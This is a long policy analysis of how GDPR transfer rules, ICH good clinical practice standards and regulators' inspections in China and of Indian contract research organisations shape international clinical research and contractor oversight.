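The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research and runs its own laboratories. As a federal agency, it could not accept the standard clauses. Robert Eiss, a senior adviser there, explained why in a 2021 brief for GA4GH, an alliance that develops standards for sharing genomic data. The clauses would require NIH to compensate others for certain losses, let a foreign body audit its systems and submit to foreign courts. American law protects federal agencies from most lawsuits unless the government has agreed to them, and NIH officials cannot waive that protection in a research contract.

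Private American universities could generally sign, so a Danish hospital might be able to send a coded record to Harvard but not to a government laboratory doing the same research. International organizations had similar difficulties. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency is in Lyon, but the GDPR treats sending it data from Copenhagen as an international transfer. According to Science|Business' *Data protections rules ‘harming EU leadership’ in health research, says report* (2021), Denmark's Statens Serum Institut stopped sending the agency data. The institute also asked NIH to return samples it had supplied for diabetes research.

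Some projects found a way around the problem. An NIH study of diabetes with Finland's public health institute stopped for 18 months and resumed, under the exception for important public interests, only after senior officials intervened. In 2021 this was still NIH's only data-sharing agreement under the GDPR. The International Genomics of Alzheimer's Project ran identical analyses on each side of the Atlantic and combined the results. *Confusion over Europe's data-protection law is stalling scientific progress* (Eiss, 2020) argues that separate analyses take longer and limit the questions researchers can ask. NIH doctors, however, failed to obtain European donor samples for experimental blood stem cell transplants.

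Legal caution probably caused some of the delay. In Times Higher Education's *US researchers see EU privacy rules as brake on collaboration*, NIH director Francis Collins said in 2018 that GDPR might not forbid existing arrangements but was vague enough that lawyers often couldn't agree. A hospital had little reason to risk a large fine for a foreign partner.

The rules could also interfere with market approval in the United States. The FDA, the American drug regulator, warned that missing or late information from companies might affect its ability to complete reviews. A European rule could stop a sponsor from sending a record that the FDA needed.

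### Where the figures of 40 and 5,000 come from

Two widely circulated figures about the damage both trace back to Eiss. The 2020 column in *Nature* put the number of stalled clinical and observational studies of cancer risk at 40 or more, but did not name the studies or explain what counted as stalled. Eiss was NIH's contact person for researchers affected by the GDPR, so the figure may be a count of cases that reached that office, though the column does not confirm this.

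Later accounts described the same 40 studies differently. Bentzen and colleagues called them "suspended or delayed", while Science|Business wrote "stalled or derailed". The difference matters because a six-month delay may do a study little harm, while losing its European patients may leave it unable to answer its research question.

The figure of 5,000 is more misleading. It became prominent through *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* (2021), a report by ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM, three networks of European academies. The report's summary gives an estimate that the GDPR affected more than 5,000 joint projects between NIH and EEA countries in 2019. The footnote cites slides from a talk by Eiss that November. NIH co-organized the event, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Representatives from the NIH, academia, industry and the European Commission attend meeting* (2019), so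 the estimate came from an interested party.

Later in their report, the academies cite the same slides for a different claim, that about 5,000 collaborations were under way. They add that the proportion involving data sharing was unknown but "probably high". Elsewhere they attribute the collaborations to the National Cancer Institute, which is one part of NIH. A few months later, Bentzen and colleagues, who included the president of one of the three networks, wrote only that about 5,000 projects existed. The number is best understood as the total that might have been at risk, and there is no good estimate of how many projects the GDPR disrupted.

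The 40 projects were all cancer studies, and Eiss gave the number as a minimum, so it would be equally wrong to divide 40 by 5,000 and conclude that the GDPR held up less than 1% of projects. The academies also acknowledge that the European Parliament's research service concluded in 2019 that the law's impact on transfers outside the EEA was neither positive nor negative. They disagree, and the individual cases support them that a problem exists, but not on how large it is.

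### The current EU-US arrangement

In *Schrems II*, decided in July 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that let certified American companies receive European data. The court objected to American surveillance law and to Europeans' lack of an effective remedy against it. It upheld the standard clauses, but anyone using them now had to assess the recipient country's law and add protections where necessary. The academies considered this a daunting task for a single research institution.

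The United States responded in October 2022 with new limits on surveillance and a special body to review Europeans' complaints. The Commission adopted an adequacy decision for the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. American companies can receive European data without the standard clauses if they certify that they follow the framework's principles. The new surveillance safeguards also cover data sent under those clauses, which makes the legal assessment easier. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who then appealed.

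This is a clear example of EU pressure changing how another government operates, a channel that Siegmann and Anderljung considered implausible for AI. But the framework mainly helped companies. In an opinion piece described by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Eiss wrote that US government agencies and publicly supported universities still struggled to receive European data. Research Professional News (2024) reported that Science Europe, a group of major research funders and institutions, thought the GDPR was still hindering international research. It is unclear how many of the original 40 studies have resumed.

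### Can coded data be anonymous to the recipient?

Eiss had also suggested that coded data should count as anonymous for a recipient without the key, provided there were other safeguards. The Court of Justice moved toward this view in September 2025, in a case about the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The board had sent coded comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data may be anonymous to a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, while remaining personal data for the sender that holds the key.

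This might mean that the record is no longer personal data for the analyst in North Carolina. But the hospital and sponsor still have their own duties, and the judgment did not settle whether senders like them need a legal basis for the transfer.

IQVIA relied on the *SRB* judgment in its dispute with the French regulator, CNIL, arguing that its databases were anonymous. CNIL disagreed because each patient had a unique identifier and the records included prescriptions, year of birth and sex. One database also had diagnoses, marital status and number of children. CNIL concluded that someone could identify patients by reasonable means, including by combining the records with public information. The data that researchers most want to share is often just as detailed, so the judgment may help least with sharing it.

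### EUCROF's code of conduct

The GDPR lets an industry write a code of conduct explaining how its members should apply the law. CROs have a practical reason to want one. EUCROF complains that each sponsor assesses CROs against its own in-house standards, so a CRO answers many different questionnaires about the same law and cannot standardize its procedures. Flow-down can thus work against the uniformity that the Brussels effect predicts. Under the GDPR, membership of an approved code is evidence that a processor offers sufficient guarantees, and regulators take it into account when deciding on fines. EUCROF hopes sponsors will accept membership in place of their questionnaires, but sponsors do not have to.

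CNIL approved the EUCROF code on September 12, 2024, and the code's monitoring body on January 29, 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *The EUCROF Code of Conduct for organisations involved in clinical research*. The code could not operate until the second approval, more than seven and a half years after the GDPR took effect.

To join, a CRO first lists the services for which it will follow the code. This list determines which of the 216 requirements apply, so a small company that only helps to write trial protocols has much less to do than one that runs whole trials. Where relevant, the CRO must have suitable contracts with sponsors and subcontractors, monitor the subcontractors' security, keep records of its data use and prepare for data breaches. More than half of the requirements (125) come from two international standards for information security and privacy. Many CROs outside Europe may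 already meet some of these, which would reduce the cost of joining.

Membership has two levels. For the first, EUCROF's supervisory committee reviews the CRO's documents. For the second, an external auditor also inspects the company. Approval lasts three years, and the committee can reprimand, suspend or expel a member. National regulators keep all their usual powers.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which Europe's regulators agree on how to apply the GDPR, reviewed a draft of the code before CNIL approved it. In its *Opinion 12/2024 on the draft decision of the French Supervisory Authority* (2024), the regulators objected that a checklist completed by the applicant would not be enough for first-level membership. They also noted that the committee was part of EUCROF and had no separate legal existence, so nobody could sanction it. They wanted the committee to remain answerable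 to the regulator and CRO representatives to be prevented from holding both of its top posts at once. EUCROF revised the code in July 2024, but first-level membership still involves no outside audit, so a sponsor should probably treat it as weaker evidence.

It is unclear how many CROs have joined the code. EUCROF has more than 360 affiliated companies, but they are not automatically members of the code, and companies outside the federation can also apply. CNIL's *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026), a map of codes across Europe, includes competing codes for clinical research from Spain and Poland.

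CROs from outside the EU can join, but only for work that the GDPR already covers. An Indian CRO could join for a trial with patients in Germany, but not for one with no connection to Europe. It might then use the same security system for all its trials, as the cost argument predicts, but it is too early to know whether CROs will do this.

The code cannot serve as a legal basis for transfers, and members must explain this to their sponsors. The GDPR does allow other codes designed for that purpose. Even if the Belgian CRO in the example met every requirement of the code, it would still need standard clauses or another legal basis before the American analyst opened the record. The code also covers CROs only when they act as processors, so it would not have applied to IQVIA's databases.

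In 2026, the EDPB accepted a certification scheme called Europrivacy as a basis for transfers, according to National Technology News' *EU expands GDPR certification to support global data transfers*. The scheme still depends on commitments from the recipient, so it may do little for a federal agency that cannot make them.

### Research and privacy

The academies want patients' data to remain protected, and they prefer a legal safeguard to consent, which they consider weaker because the patient gives up some security. They mainly propose revising the standard clauses, or writing a separate set for research, so that public institutions abroad can sign them. Another GA4GH brief suggests an adequacy decision for the research sector alone.

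There is a good case that the present system treats similar research differently for reasons unrelated to its value or the care taken with the data. Jasper Bovenberg and colleagues argue, according to European Pharmaceutical Review, that biomedical research poses negligible privacy risks because it uses personal data to reach general conclusions, not to profile individuals. Delays in sharing data can also harm patients, particularly those with rare diseases, because a single country may have too few of them to study.

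But the transfer rules also protect people against governments that may demand the data, not just against careless researchers. They give people a way to complain or go to court if something goes wrong. The immunity that kept NIH from signing could also leave a European patient without a remedy. The United States sees a risk too and has set its own limits on sending health data to China.

Patients' views are more mixed than some advocates suggest. Bentzen and colleagues write that the academies' report found strong patient support for using data in research. But the report cites a review that found broad support provided researchers protect confidentiality, and a survey in 22 countries that found relatively little willingness to donate data, especially for use by several organizations.

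The academies therefore have a stronger case for different clauses than for an exemption. A workable agreement would need to give patients a remedy that a public agency can legally accept, perhaps through a complaints body in the agency's own country. In the GA4GH brief, Eiss cites a precedent from criminal justice, where the EU and the United States agreed on common privacy safeguards in 2017.

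## Good clinical practice: from three regions to a worldwide standard

Unlike the GDPR, which began as one region's law, the main standard for drug trials began as an agreement between regulators and drug companies from the EU, Japan and the United States, who wrote it in 1996. Countries that had not taken part adopted it later. The standard also deals directly with contractors, so it is a good test of how far down a research supply chain a rule can apply when regulators in all the largest drug markets support it.

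### Why three regions wanted one standard

Good clinical practice (GCP) covers how researchers design, run, record and report trials on people. *Clinical Research in Resource-Limited Settings* traces the demand for a common standard to the Declaration of Helsinki, the ethical principles for medical research that the World Medical Association adopted in 1964. Once the declaration was in use, the FDA had to reject data from countries whose ethical and safety standards differed from its own. A company whose data was rejected might have to repeat the trial, at great expense and with new patients taking an unproven drug.

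ICH adopted its GCP guideline, E6, on May 1, 1996. According to its introduction, E6 was meant to give the three regions a single standard that would help their regulators accept each other's data. The drafters also considered existing practice in Australia, Canada and the Nordic countries, and at the World Health Organization.

Drug companies had good reason to follow the guideline everywhere they ran a major trial. If a sponsor wants to submit a trial's results in all three regions, every hospital in the trial has to satisfy all three regulators, so the sponsor cannot run different sites under different standards. This is the non-divisible conduct that Bradford described, but it applies only within a single trial. The same hospital can follow looser procedures in a study that no strict regulator will review.

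E6 helps a regulator decide whether it can trust how a trial was conducted. The regulator may still find that the drug's benefit is too small, or that the trial's patients differ too much from those in its own country.

### How a guideline becomes binding

E6 has no legal force of its own. *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations* (McMahon, Conway and colleagues, 2009) notes that it is usually not legally binding, and that British regulators conceded this. E6 gains force when a government writes it into national law, or when a drug regulator refuses to rely on trials that ignored it. Because drugs need approval before they can be sold, the threat of refusal also affects hospitals in countries with no GCP law.

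Several Asian governments soon wrote codes of their own. *The importance of Good Clinical Practice guidelines* lists Singapore in 1998, China and Malaysia in 1999, Thailand in 2000 and Indonesia in 2001. Malaysia acted because drug companies increasingly wanted to run trials there. It kept E6's basic principles and changed some details to suit local requirements. This is the de jure route, in which governments copy a foreign rule. Bradford expected exporters to lobby their own governments for such a rule, but Malaysia adopted one to attract foreign business.

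Countries also adopt new versions at different speeds. ICH's regulators endorsed the third revision, E6(R3), on January 6, 2025. It took effect in the EU on July 23, 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). China applied it from March 31, 2026, according to ClinRegs' *China Profile Updated*. For the eight months between those dates, EU and Chinese hospitals in the same trial could be working under different official versions.

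### What the sponsor keeps when it hires a CRO

E6 lets a sponsor transfer any or all of its trial work to a CRO, but the sponsor still has ultimate responsibility for that work, including patient safety and data reliability. The sponsor also keeps any task that the contract does not specifically transfer. If the contract doesn't mention safety reports, for example, the sponsor has to handle them.

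Under the third revision, the sponsor assesses whether the CRO can do the work before they sign a contract, and should have access to information such as the CRO's written procedures and performance figures. In the contract, the CRO agrees to follow GCP and the trial protocol, the detailed plan for the study. The CRO should also report incidents that might affect patients or results. During the trial, the sponsor monitors the work by checking records and visiting hospitals, or pays someone else to do so.

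An audit is separate from this routine monitoring. Auditors independent of the trial examine whether the arrangements for running it are adequate. The sponsor decides what to audit and how often, taking into account the number of patients, the risks to them, any known problems and the trial's importance to an application for approval.

E6 does not require an audit in every trial. It explains how to conduct audits "when performed", and the 1996 text was similarly conditional. The pressure to audit comes mainly from the sponsor's risk. A CRO can agree to compensate the sponsor for its mistakes, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China on the Move* (2026) warns that such a promise does not make data rejected by a regulator acceptable. Compensation might cover the wasted study, but probably not years of lost sales.

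Regulators also learn little from sponsors' audits. E6 advises regulators not to request audit reports routinely, to protect the audits' independence and value. An auditor who expected a regulator to read every report might write less candidly. Regulators can ask for a report if they suspect serious violations, but otherwise they depend on their own inspections. European inspectors, for instance, have found serious problems at Indian CROs that sponsors were supposed to be overseeing.

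### How the duty changed in 2016 and 2025

The sponsor's final responsibility has not changed since 1996. The revisions changed which contractors it has to watch, and how closely.

| | 1996 text | 2016 revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has final responsibility | Sponsor | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Contractors named in the rule | CROs | CROs | All service providers |
| Work that a contractor subcontracts | No separate rule | Sponsor oversees all of it | Sponsor oversees the important activities |
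| How closely to check | Largely the sponsor's decision | According to risk | According to risk, with more emphasis on avoiding unnecessary work |

The 2016 revision, E6(R2), extended sponsors' oversight to a CRO's subcontractors, such as laboratories and software suppliers. It also directed sponsors to identify the data and procedures that matter most and concentrate their checks on those.

The third revision applies the rule to more companies but requires less in some cases. "Service provider" clearly includes a company that supplies only an electronic patient diary, which might not have considered itself a CRO. However, the sponsor now needs to oversee only "important" subcontracted activities. A provider can also use a quality system it built for other customers, if that system suits the trial. This makes it easier for general software companies, including suppliers of AI tools, to work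 on trials, but the sponsor must judge whether a system designed for another industry is good enough.

Annex 2, which ICH combined with the main text in June 2026, extends the duty beyond contractors. It takes effect in the EU on January 15, 2027, and covers trials that use data from ordinary health care, such as insurance claims or hospital records. The sponsor should arrange access to each patient's data for itself and for regulators. For data that support a trial's main findings, the sponsor should also be able to check the original medical records. If the owner will not allow this, the sponsor should consult the regulator.

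An insurer that collected its records to pay bills has much less reason to accept an inspector than a contract research organization that depends on trial contracts for its income. The sponsor is still responsible for overseeing how anyone extracts and combines the data, even when it has little bargaining power over them.

### What German sponsors did

*Current practice and perspectives in CRO oversight*, by Hennig, Knoerzer and colleagues, provides some evidence of how sponsors carry out this duty. Between August and October 2015, they approached 25 members of the German association of research-based drug companies for a survey, and 18 replied. The published results cover statistics and data management, where an error can change a trial's conclusions without anyone at the hospital noticing.

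All the companies had some form of oversight, but they relied mainly on spot checks and used standard checklists mostly for data formats. In 12 of 16 responses, the sponsor's statisticians and data managers were appropriately involved in preparing the CRO's contract. In the other four they were not, which worries Hennig and colleagues because oversight depends heavily on the contract. About 11% of respondents had no specific requirements for checking data quality, though some may have left this to the CRO's contract.

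Most sponsors also imposed their own standards for data quality and statistical reports. This fits EUCROF's complaint that CROs have to meet different demands for each client. Under E6, all sponsors are responsible for the same thing, but they can check it in different ways.

About three-quarters of respondents required CROs to use a common format for trial data. Hennig and colleagues suggest that the others may have seen too little benefit in doing so when they did not plan to submit the data to the American or Japanese regulator. If so, those regulators influenced how German companies handled data, but only in trials meant for the American or Japanese market.

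The survey probably makes oversight look better than it was, because the companies described their own practices and those that neglected oversight had less reason to reply. Small biotechnology firms without statistics departments were not in the sample, although they may depend on CROs the most. The survey also came before the 2016 revision, so it cannot show whether the new duty to oversee subcontractors changed anything. It did not measure whether closer oversight produced better data.

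### China orders a check of 1,622 applications

China is a harder test of whether the standard affects conduct. It had a GCP code from 1999, but for years many of its trials did not meet that code. On July 22, 2015, the Chinese drug regulator, then the CFDA, ordered companies to check the trial data behind 1,622 pending applications for domestic and imported drugs. *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016), from the regulator's inspection center, CFDI, describes how the companies had responded by August 28.

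| Response | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a report on their own data | 1,094 | 67% |
| Withdrew the application | 317 | 20% |
| Asked to do without some or all trials | 193 | 12% |
| Did not respond, or joint applicants disagreed | 18 | 1% |

Most companies were still standing by their data. Inspections began in October. On November 10, the regulator published the points inspectors would check, and the next day it announced its first rejections, of 11 drugs from eight companies. Many more companies then withdrew. CFDI's list of announcements includes 848 withdrawals between November 26, 2015 and May 27, 2016. The timing suggests that the prospect of an inspection had more effect than the original order to check the data.

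By the end of June 2016, inspectors had examined 68 drugs at 119 trial institutions and 23 laboratories, and the regulator had rejected 30 applications. Of these, 26 relied on bioequivalence trials, which test whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. In some of these trials, researchers had compared the generic with itself, so the results were bound to match. One hospital employee had filled in temperature records from January 2008 but had not started work there until August. A laboratory reported analyses from 2010 on equipment whose factory certificate dated from March 2011.

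Inspectors found other problems in larger trials, where researchers had changed recorded symptoms to qualify patients for a study, filled in diaries that patients should have kept themselves, and failed to report serious side effects properly.

These failures also raise questions about oversight, because 126 CROs had worked on the trials. CFDI's *药物临床试验数据现场核查要点*, a checklist for on-site inspections of trial data, covers records showing that the sponsor and CRO had done their jobs, such as monitoring and audit records. CFDI did not state in its report how often those records were missing, so it is unclear whether sponsors missed the false data, ignored them or helped produce them.

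Foreign regulators probably did not force the campaign, since the threat of rejection came from China's own regulator. Fassbender reports in *CFDA* that, according to the European Medicines Agency, China provided less than 1% of the patients in the main trials submitted to it. The agency had coordinated only 12 GCP inspections there since 2000, and just one produced critical findings. Foreign influence is easier to see in the training. CFDI brought in overseas experts to teach its inspectors and ran a course on international trials with Peking University and an Asia-Pacific economic body.

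### Why this does not show that 80% were fraudulent

In September 2016, news reports claimed that 80% of China's clinical trial data were fraudulent. The figure came from the number of withdrawn applications. By the end of June, companies had withdrawn 1,193 of 1,429, or 83%. The total of 1,429 appears to exclude the 193 applicants that had asked to be exempted from trials.

A withdrawal does not mean that the regulator found fraud. The regulator explained that some companies had breached GCP in ways that could affect the results, some had incomplete or untraceable records, and some had false data, part of which might be deliberate fraud. A company that had lost its original laboratory records could not prove its results were real, even if they were.

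The procedure also encouraged companies to withdraw when in doubt. From March 2016, CFDI published the names of drugs it planned to inspect and gave companies ten working days' notice. It accepted no withdrawals after setting an inspection date. Companies that withdrew in time might be able to reapply, since the regulator issued instructions for doing so in June 2016. Those that stayed risked an official rejection and an investigation. Withdrawing could therefore be a sensible choice for an honest company with poor records as well as for one that had invented patients.

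The regulator's own figure was much lower. It had rejected 30 applications for problems with authenticity, about 2% of the total by its count. But it had verified only 117 applications, so it had rejected 26% of those it checked. Even this rate is a poor guide to Chinese trials in general, because CFDI did not choose drugs at random and many of the worst applications were probably no longer under review.

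Failure rates also differed greatly between types of trial, which a single percentage does not show. If all 30 rejected drugs were among the 68 that CFDI had inspected by June, then 26 of 35 bioequivalence trials failed, compared with 4 of 33 larger trials. The checks exposed a serious problem, especially in the testing of generics, but they cannot be used to estimate how much Chinese trial data was fraudulent.

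### Did regulatory reform bring more trials to China?

China joined ICH in 2017, and the number of trials there has risen sharply. In testimony to a US House committee, *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, Bollyky (2026) attributes much of the increase to regulation. By this account, China cracked down on false data, let foreign companies include Chinese hospitals in international trials, adopted ICH's GCP guideline, and cut trial approval times from years to weeks. Bollyky also credits a dense network of contract research and manufacturing companies, hospitals that can enroll hundreds of patients, and the government's industrial policy. China's share of new trials worldwide rose from 1% in 2009 to about 30% in 2024.

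*From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026) instead attributes 43% of the growth in cancer trials to a health insurance reform. Before 2016, China's national insurance covered mainly generics, so most patients had to pay for new drugs themselves. The government then began negotiating prices each year and covering the drugs whose makers agreed. *China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*, a research summary from SCCEI, a Stanford center on the Chinese economy, reports that prices of covered cancer drugs fell by 66% on average but sales volumes rose by nearly 900%. Revenue from these drugs rose by 500%, which gave companies a much stronger reason to develop new ones.

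To separate the reform's effect from other changes, Barwick and colleagues compared diseases by how much insurance coverage they gained. Trials increased most for the diseases that gained the most coverage, and did not increase systematically for diseases that the scheme never covered. Companies started 1,004 more cancer trials in 2024 than in 2016, and the researchers attribute about 439 of these to the reform. Growth in scientific knowledge and the return of researchers from the United States explain another 24% of the increase. Joining international regulatory standards, industrial subsidies and clearing the backlog of trial applications together explain less than 1%. About a third of the increase remains unexplained.

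This is stronger evidence than Bollyky's account, which lists plausible causes without estimating how much each contributed. Domestic firms also accounted for 88% of the growth in innovative trials after 2015. If ICH membership had mattered mainly by making China attractive to multinationals, they should have accounted for more of that growth.

The regulatory reforms may still have been important, despite the figure of less than 1%. They applied to every disease at about the same time, so a comparison between diseases is poorly suited to measuring their effect. The insurance reform may also have depended on them, because a company that expects to sell more cancer drugs can start a trial quickly only if the regulator approves it quickly. Bollyky was mainly explaining why companies first test new drugs on people in China, where early trials cost a third to a half as much as in the United States.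 The insurance estimate covers cancer trials of all kinds, so the two accounts are partly about different things.

### More trials and better trials

Neither account measures whether researchers now conduct trials better. Barwick and colleagues found that Chinese trials had become more original, with more drugs that work in new ways and more comparisons against existing treatments instead of placebos. But an original trial can still have missing records or patients who never gave proper consent.

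Some of their results do suggest that foreign companies trust Chinese research more than they used to. Deals in which multinationals license drugs from Chinese companies doubled relative to 2015. A multinational is likely to examine the data before it pays for a drug, so this is indirect evidence that the data are reliable. But it applies only to the drugs companies chose to license, and it provides little information about how patients were treated. Bollyky doubts that China protects patients well enough, or that the FDA inspects enough Chinese trials to know.

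The best evidence would come from repeating the 2015 exercise on a random sample of applications, using the same grounds for rejection. A large fall in the failure rate would show that conduct had improved. Even then, it would be difficult to tell how much of the improvement came from E6 and how much from fear of another campaign.

### China's rules in 2026

China has now revised its own rules to fit the third revision, E6(R3). *Navigating the New GCP* (Wang and Gao, 2026) reports that a revised national code took effect on September 1, 2026. It has 54 articles, down from 83, largely because the drafters removed three chapters on subjects that E6(R3) already covers. The *Question and Answer Document on Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials* (2026), from NMPA, the CFDA's successor, explains that the national code is the basis for enforcement and that E6(R3) supplies the operational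 detail. A sponsor in China therefore has to follow both.

The national code goes further on contractors than the international text, E6(R3). Article 36 of NMPA's *Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials (Revised 2026)* (2026) requires the sponsor to supervise its service providers and any work they subcontract. A provider also needs the sponsor's written consent before it subcontracts. E6(R3) does not require this consent, although the GDPR has a similar rule for personal data.

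The consent rule immediately affects contracts. Many agreements let a CRO hire subcontractors after only notifying the sponsor, and the new code makes no exception for those signed before September. Greenberg Traurig advises sponsors to tell their contractors in writing that they now need consent, and to amend the contracts gradually. A multinational could limit the new clause to China or add it to its worldwide template. If many add it to the template, a Chinese rule will shape contracts between companies elsewhere.

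CFDI has also changed its criteria for inspecting trials. The earlier version, *药品注册核查要点与判定原则（药物临床试验）（试行）* (2021), let inspectors visit a sponsor or CRO if necessary. The new version, *药品注册核查要点与判定原则（药物临床试验）* (2026), adds laboratories and all other service providers. It also has a new part on how the sponsor manages the trial. Among other things, inspectors check whether the sponsor assessed its contractors before choosing them, supervised them, and approved their subcontracting. CFDI (2026) explains separately that inspectors can make these checks at the hospital and extend the inspection to the sponsor's premises if they need to.

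However, an inspection has only two results, pass or fail, and poor oversight is not itself a listed reason to fail. The listed reasons include invented data, hidden side effects, untraceable key data, swapped drugs and refusal to cooperate. Several match what inspectors found in 2015. A sponsor that never supervised its CRO might still pass if the data turned out to be sound, though it could face penalties under other rules. The criteria therefore give sponsors a stronger incentive to have reliable data than to supervise contractors whose work happens to go well.

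China's rules may also apply to trials outside the country. Under regulations that accompany the drug law, companies that develop a drug abroad for registration in China must follow Chinese standards. Greenberg Traurig thinks this could cover a trial with no Chinese hospitals, but notes that no inspection has tested this. Fines for a foreign sponsor are also uncertain, because the main penalty provision names manufacturers, distributors, trial institutions and companies that already hold a Chinese approval. The greater risk for a foreign sponsor is that China will refuse its data, the same threat that made E6 effective.

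### Does E6 suit poorer countries?

A standard from the richest drug markets, written for commercial trials, may fit other places badly. *Implementation of good clinical practice in clinical research*, a study of a trial in a low-resource setting, reports the criticism that E6 took a strictly regulatory approach and left out much that matters in such places. E6 did not direct sponsors to share the benefits of the research, consider its effects on the community or strengthen local research capacity, so a sponsor could follow every rule and leave the hospital no better able to run its own trials.

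Other critics doubt how well the rules achieve their own aims. *Defining clinical trial quality from the perspective of resource-limited settings*, which draws on interviews about trials in sub-Saharan Africa, notes that the guideline's development drew criticism for lacking an evidence base, and points to growing evidence that extensive monitoring was an ineffective way to ensure quality. *Promoting good health research practice in low- and middle-income countries* credits E6 with improving trials, but describes higher costs, overwhelming paperwork, and too much attention to procedure and too little to science. These burdens are heaviest for a hospital with few staff, where the doctor who completes the forms may also be treating the patients.

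The definition of a sponsor causes a further difficulty, because E6 assumes that one organization starts the trial and can take responsibility for it. In a malaria trial, a foundation may pay, a European university may design the study and an African hospital may run it. *Sponsorship in non-commercial clinical trials* argues that the usual definitions do not fit such arrangements, and calls for standard contracts suited to them. If the hospital becomes the sponsor on paper, it takes on responsibility for contractors it may have had no part in choosing.

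Some of these complaints apply to academic research in general. McMahon and colleagues argued that E6 was inapplicable to most noncommercial trials and was damaging them in Europe, where hospitals have far more money. They urged other regions to learn from Europe's mistake. E6 covers trials whose results will go to a drug regulator, and in 1996 ICH added only that its principles "may also be applied" to other studies. The trouble arises partly because people treat this suggestion as a requirement.

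The third revision addresses many of the practical objections. Under its principles, procedures should be proportionate to the risks and the importance of the data, and sponsors should not burden hospitals unnecessarily. Sponsors can use methods other than those in its annexes if they can justify them. Where national rules allow it, a trial can have several sponsors that divide the responsibilities in a written agreement. They share any responsibility they don't assign. This could help the foundation, the university and the hospital in the malaria example if the two richer partners agree to sign as sponsors.

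The revision does less about fairness. It says that trial patients should represent the people who will use the drug, and it encourages sponsors to consult patients and their communities. None of its eleven principles requires a sponsor to build local capacity or share benefits. Governments and sponsors now treat E6 as the general standard for trials, so whatever it omits is easy to leave out of a contract. ICH might reasonably reply that a guideline on reliable data and patient safety cannot settle every question about global health research.

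It is also uncertain whether hospitals will notice the new flexibility. The 2016 revision promised more efficient oversight, yet *Stakeholders’ views on the most and least helpful aspects* still lists inflexibility and difficulties in poorer countries among the published criticisms of E6. A sponsor gains little by asking a small hospital for fewer documents, and it may lose an approval if an inspector later asks for a missing document. Many sponsors may therefore keep their old checklists, even though the guideline no longer calls for everything on them.

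## European inspections of contract research organisations in India

European drug regulators cannot close a clinic in Hyderabad, but they can inspect it and, if they stop trusting its data, take the medicines it tested off the European market. Since 2014 they have done this to customers of several Indian CROs that broke the E6 standard for good clinical practice. These cases are a good test of whether controlling access to a market can change how a contractor on another continent behaves.

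### Bioequivalence studies

A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually relies on a bioequivalence study instead of repeating the large trials that showed the original works. The study shows that the generic releases the same amount of active substance in the body as the original. Volunteers typically take the generic on one occasion and the original on another. Staff draw blood at set times after each dose, and a laboratory measures the drug in each sample to produce a concentration profile, the rise and fall of the drug in a volunteer's blood. For most drugs, regulators compare total exposure and peak concentration, and the 90% confidence interval for each ratio of generic to original must lie between 80% and 125%.

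Such a study is fairly easy to fake. If staff draw all the blood samples from people given the original drug, the profiles will match no matter how poor the generic is.

Data from one contract research organisation (CRO) can support hundreds of products. A CRO works for many drug companies, and Citeline's *Combating Bioequivalence Data Fraud* notes that several applications can use the same study. Regulators also count each form and strength separately, so a 5 mg tablet and a 10 mg tablet count as two products. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates drug regulation in the EU, lists about 50 active substances in its review of GVK Biosciences, but the review covered more than 1,000 forms and strengths. News reports of "700 drugs" therefore overstate the number of different medicines.

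### Two inspections in Hyderabad

GVK Biosciences was a fast-growing CRO in Hyderabad. Dinesh Thakur, who had earlier exposed falsified data at the drug company Ranbaxy, obtained the French inspection reports on GVK and described them in *There's No Romance in This Story of Fudged Clinical Trials*, published in The Wire. The case began in May 2012, when a former employee sent an anonymous email to the World Health Organization (WHO) and to regulators in the United States and several European countries. The email alleged that GVK had replaced the concentration profiles of 14 people in a study of felodipine, a blood pressure drug, because the real ones would have made the study fail.

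The French regulator, ANSM, inspected GVK with other regulators that June. In its final report in July 2013, it judged the felodipine allegation highly credible. But the study was meant for the American market, so ANSM could do little except advise other regulators to check GVK's data very carefully.

ANSM returned in May 2014 and found falsified electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, in all nine trials it examined. Traces filed under different volunteers' names seemed to come from one person, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA recommends suspending drugs tested by GVK at Hyderabad site*. In a letter quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA opens investigation into India’s GVK Bio over ECG falsifications* (2014), an EMA official wrote that at least ten people were involved and that the falsifications ran from at least July 2008 to 2013. If those dates are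 right, some staff were still falsifying traces after the first inspection.

### From nine trials to 700 products

The EMA began its review on September 25, 2014, at the European Commission's request. GaBI Online's *EMA recommends suspending generics from GVK Bio* reports that Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg suspended 25 generics before the review ended.

For each product, the EMA's medicines committee checked whether the company had enough evidence from sources other than GVK's Hyderabad site. *GVK Biosciences* (2015), the EMA's January announcement of the findings, reports that more than 300 forms and strengths passed this test. The committee recommended suspending the rest, about 700. Companies asked it to re-examine seven medicines, and it cleared one, a nebivolol tablet whose owner had resolved the concerns. On July 16, 2015, the Commission made the suspensions binding, and member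 states had until August 20 to carry them out.

National regulators could keep a critical medicine on sale if the alternatives would not meet patients' needs, and the company then had 12 months to submit new data. Countries could delay suspending these medicines for up to 24 months, according to Medical Xpress' *EU suspends sale of 700 generic drugs made in India* (2015). Each country decided which medicines were critical, so a medicine could stay on sale in one member state while it was suspended in another.

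The EMA's *GVK Biosciences*, which records the final outcome, repeats that there was no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work. The British regulator also called the suspensions precautionary in MHRA's *GVK Biosciences*. These statements are only modestly reassuring, because a generic that delivers too little of a blood pressure drug might leave some patients with slightly higher blood pressure, and few doctors would think to blame the tablet. But the suspensions did not show that the generics were bad either, and by late July 2015 regulators had reauthorized a few of them based on studies done elsewhere.

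### GVK's defense
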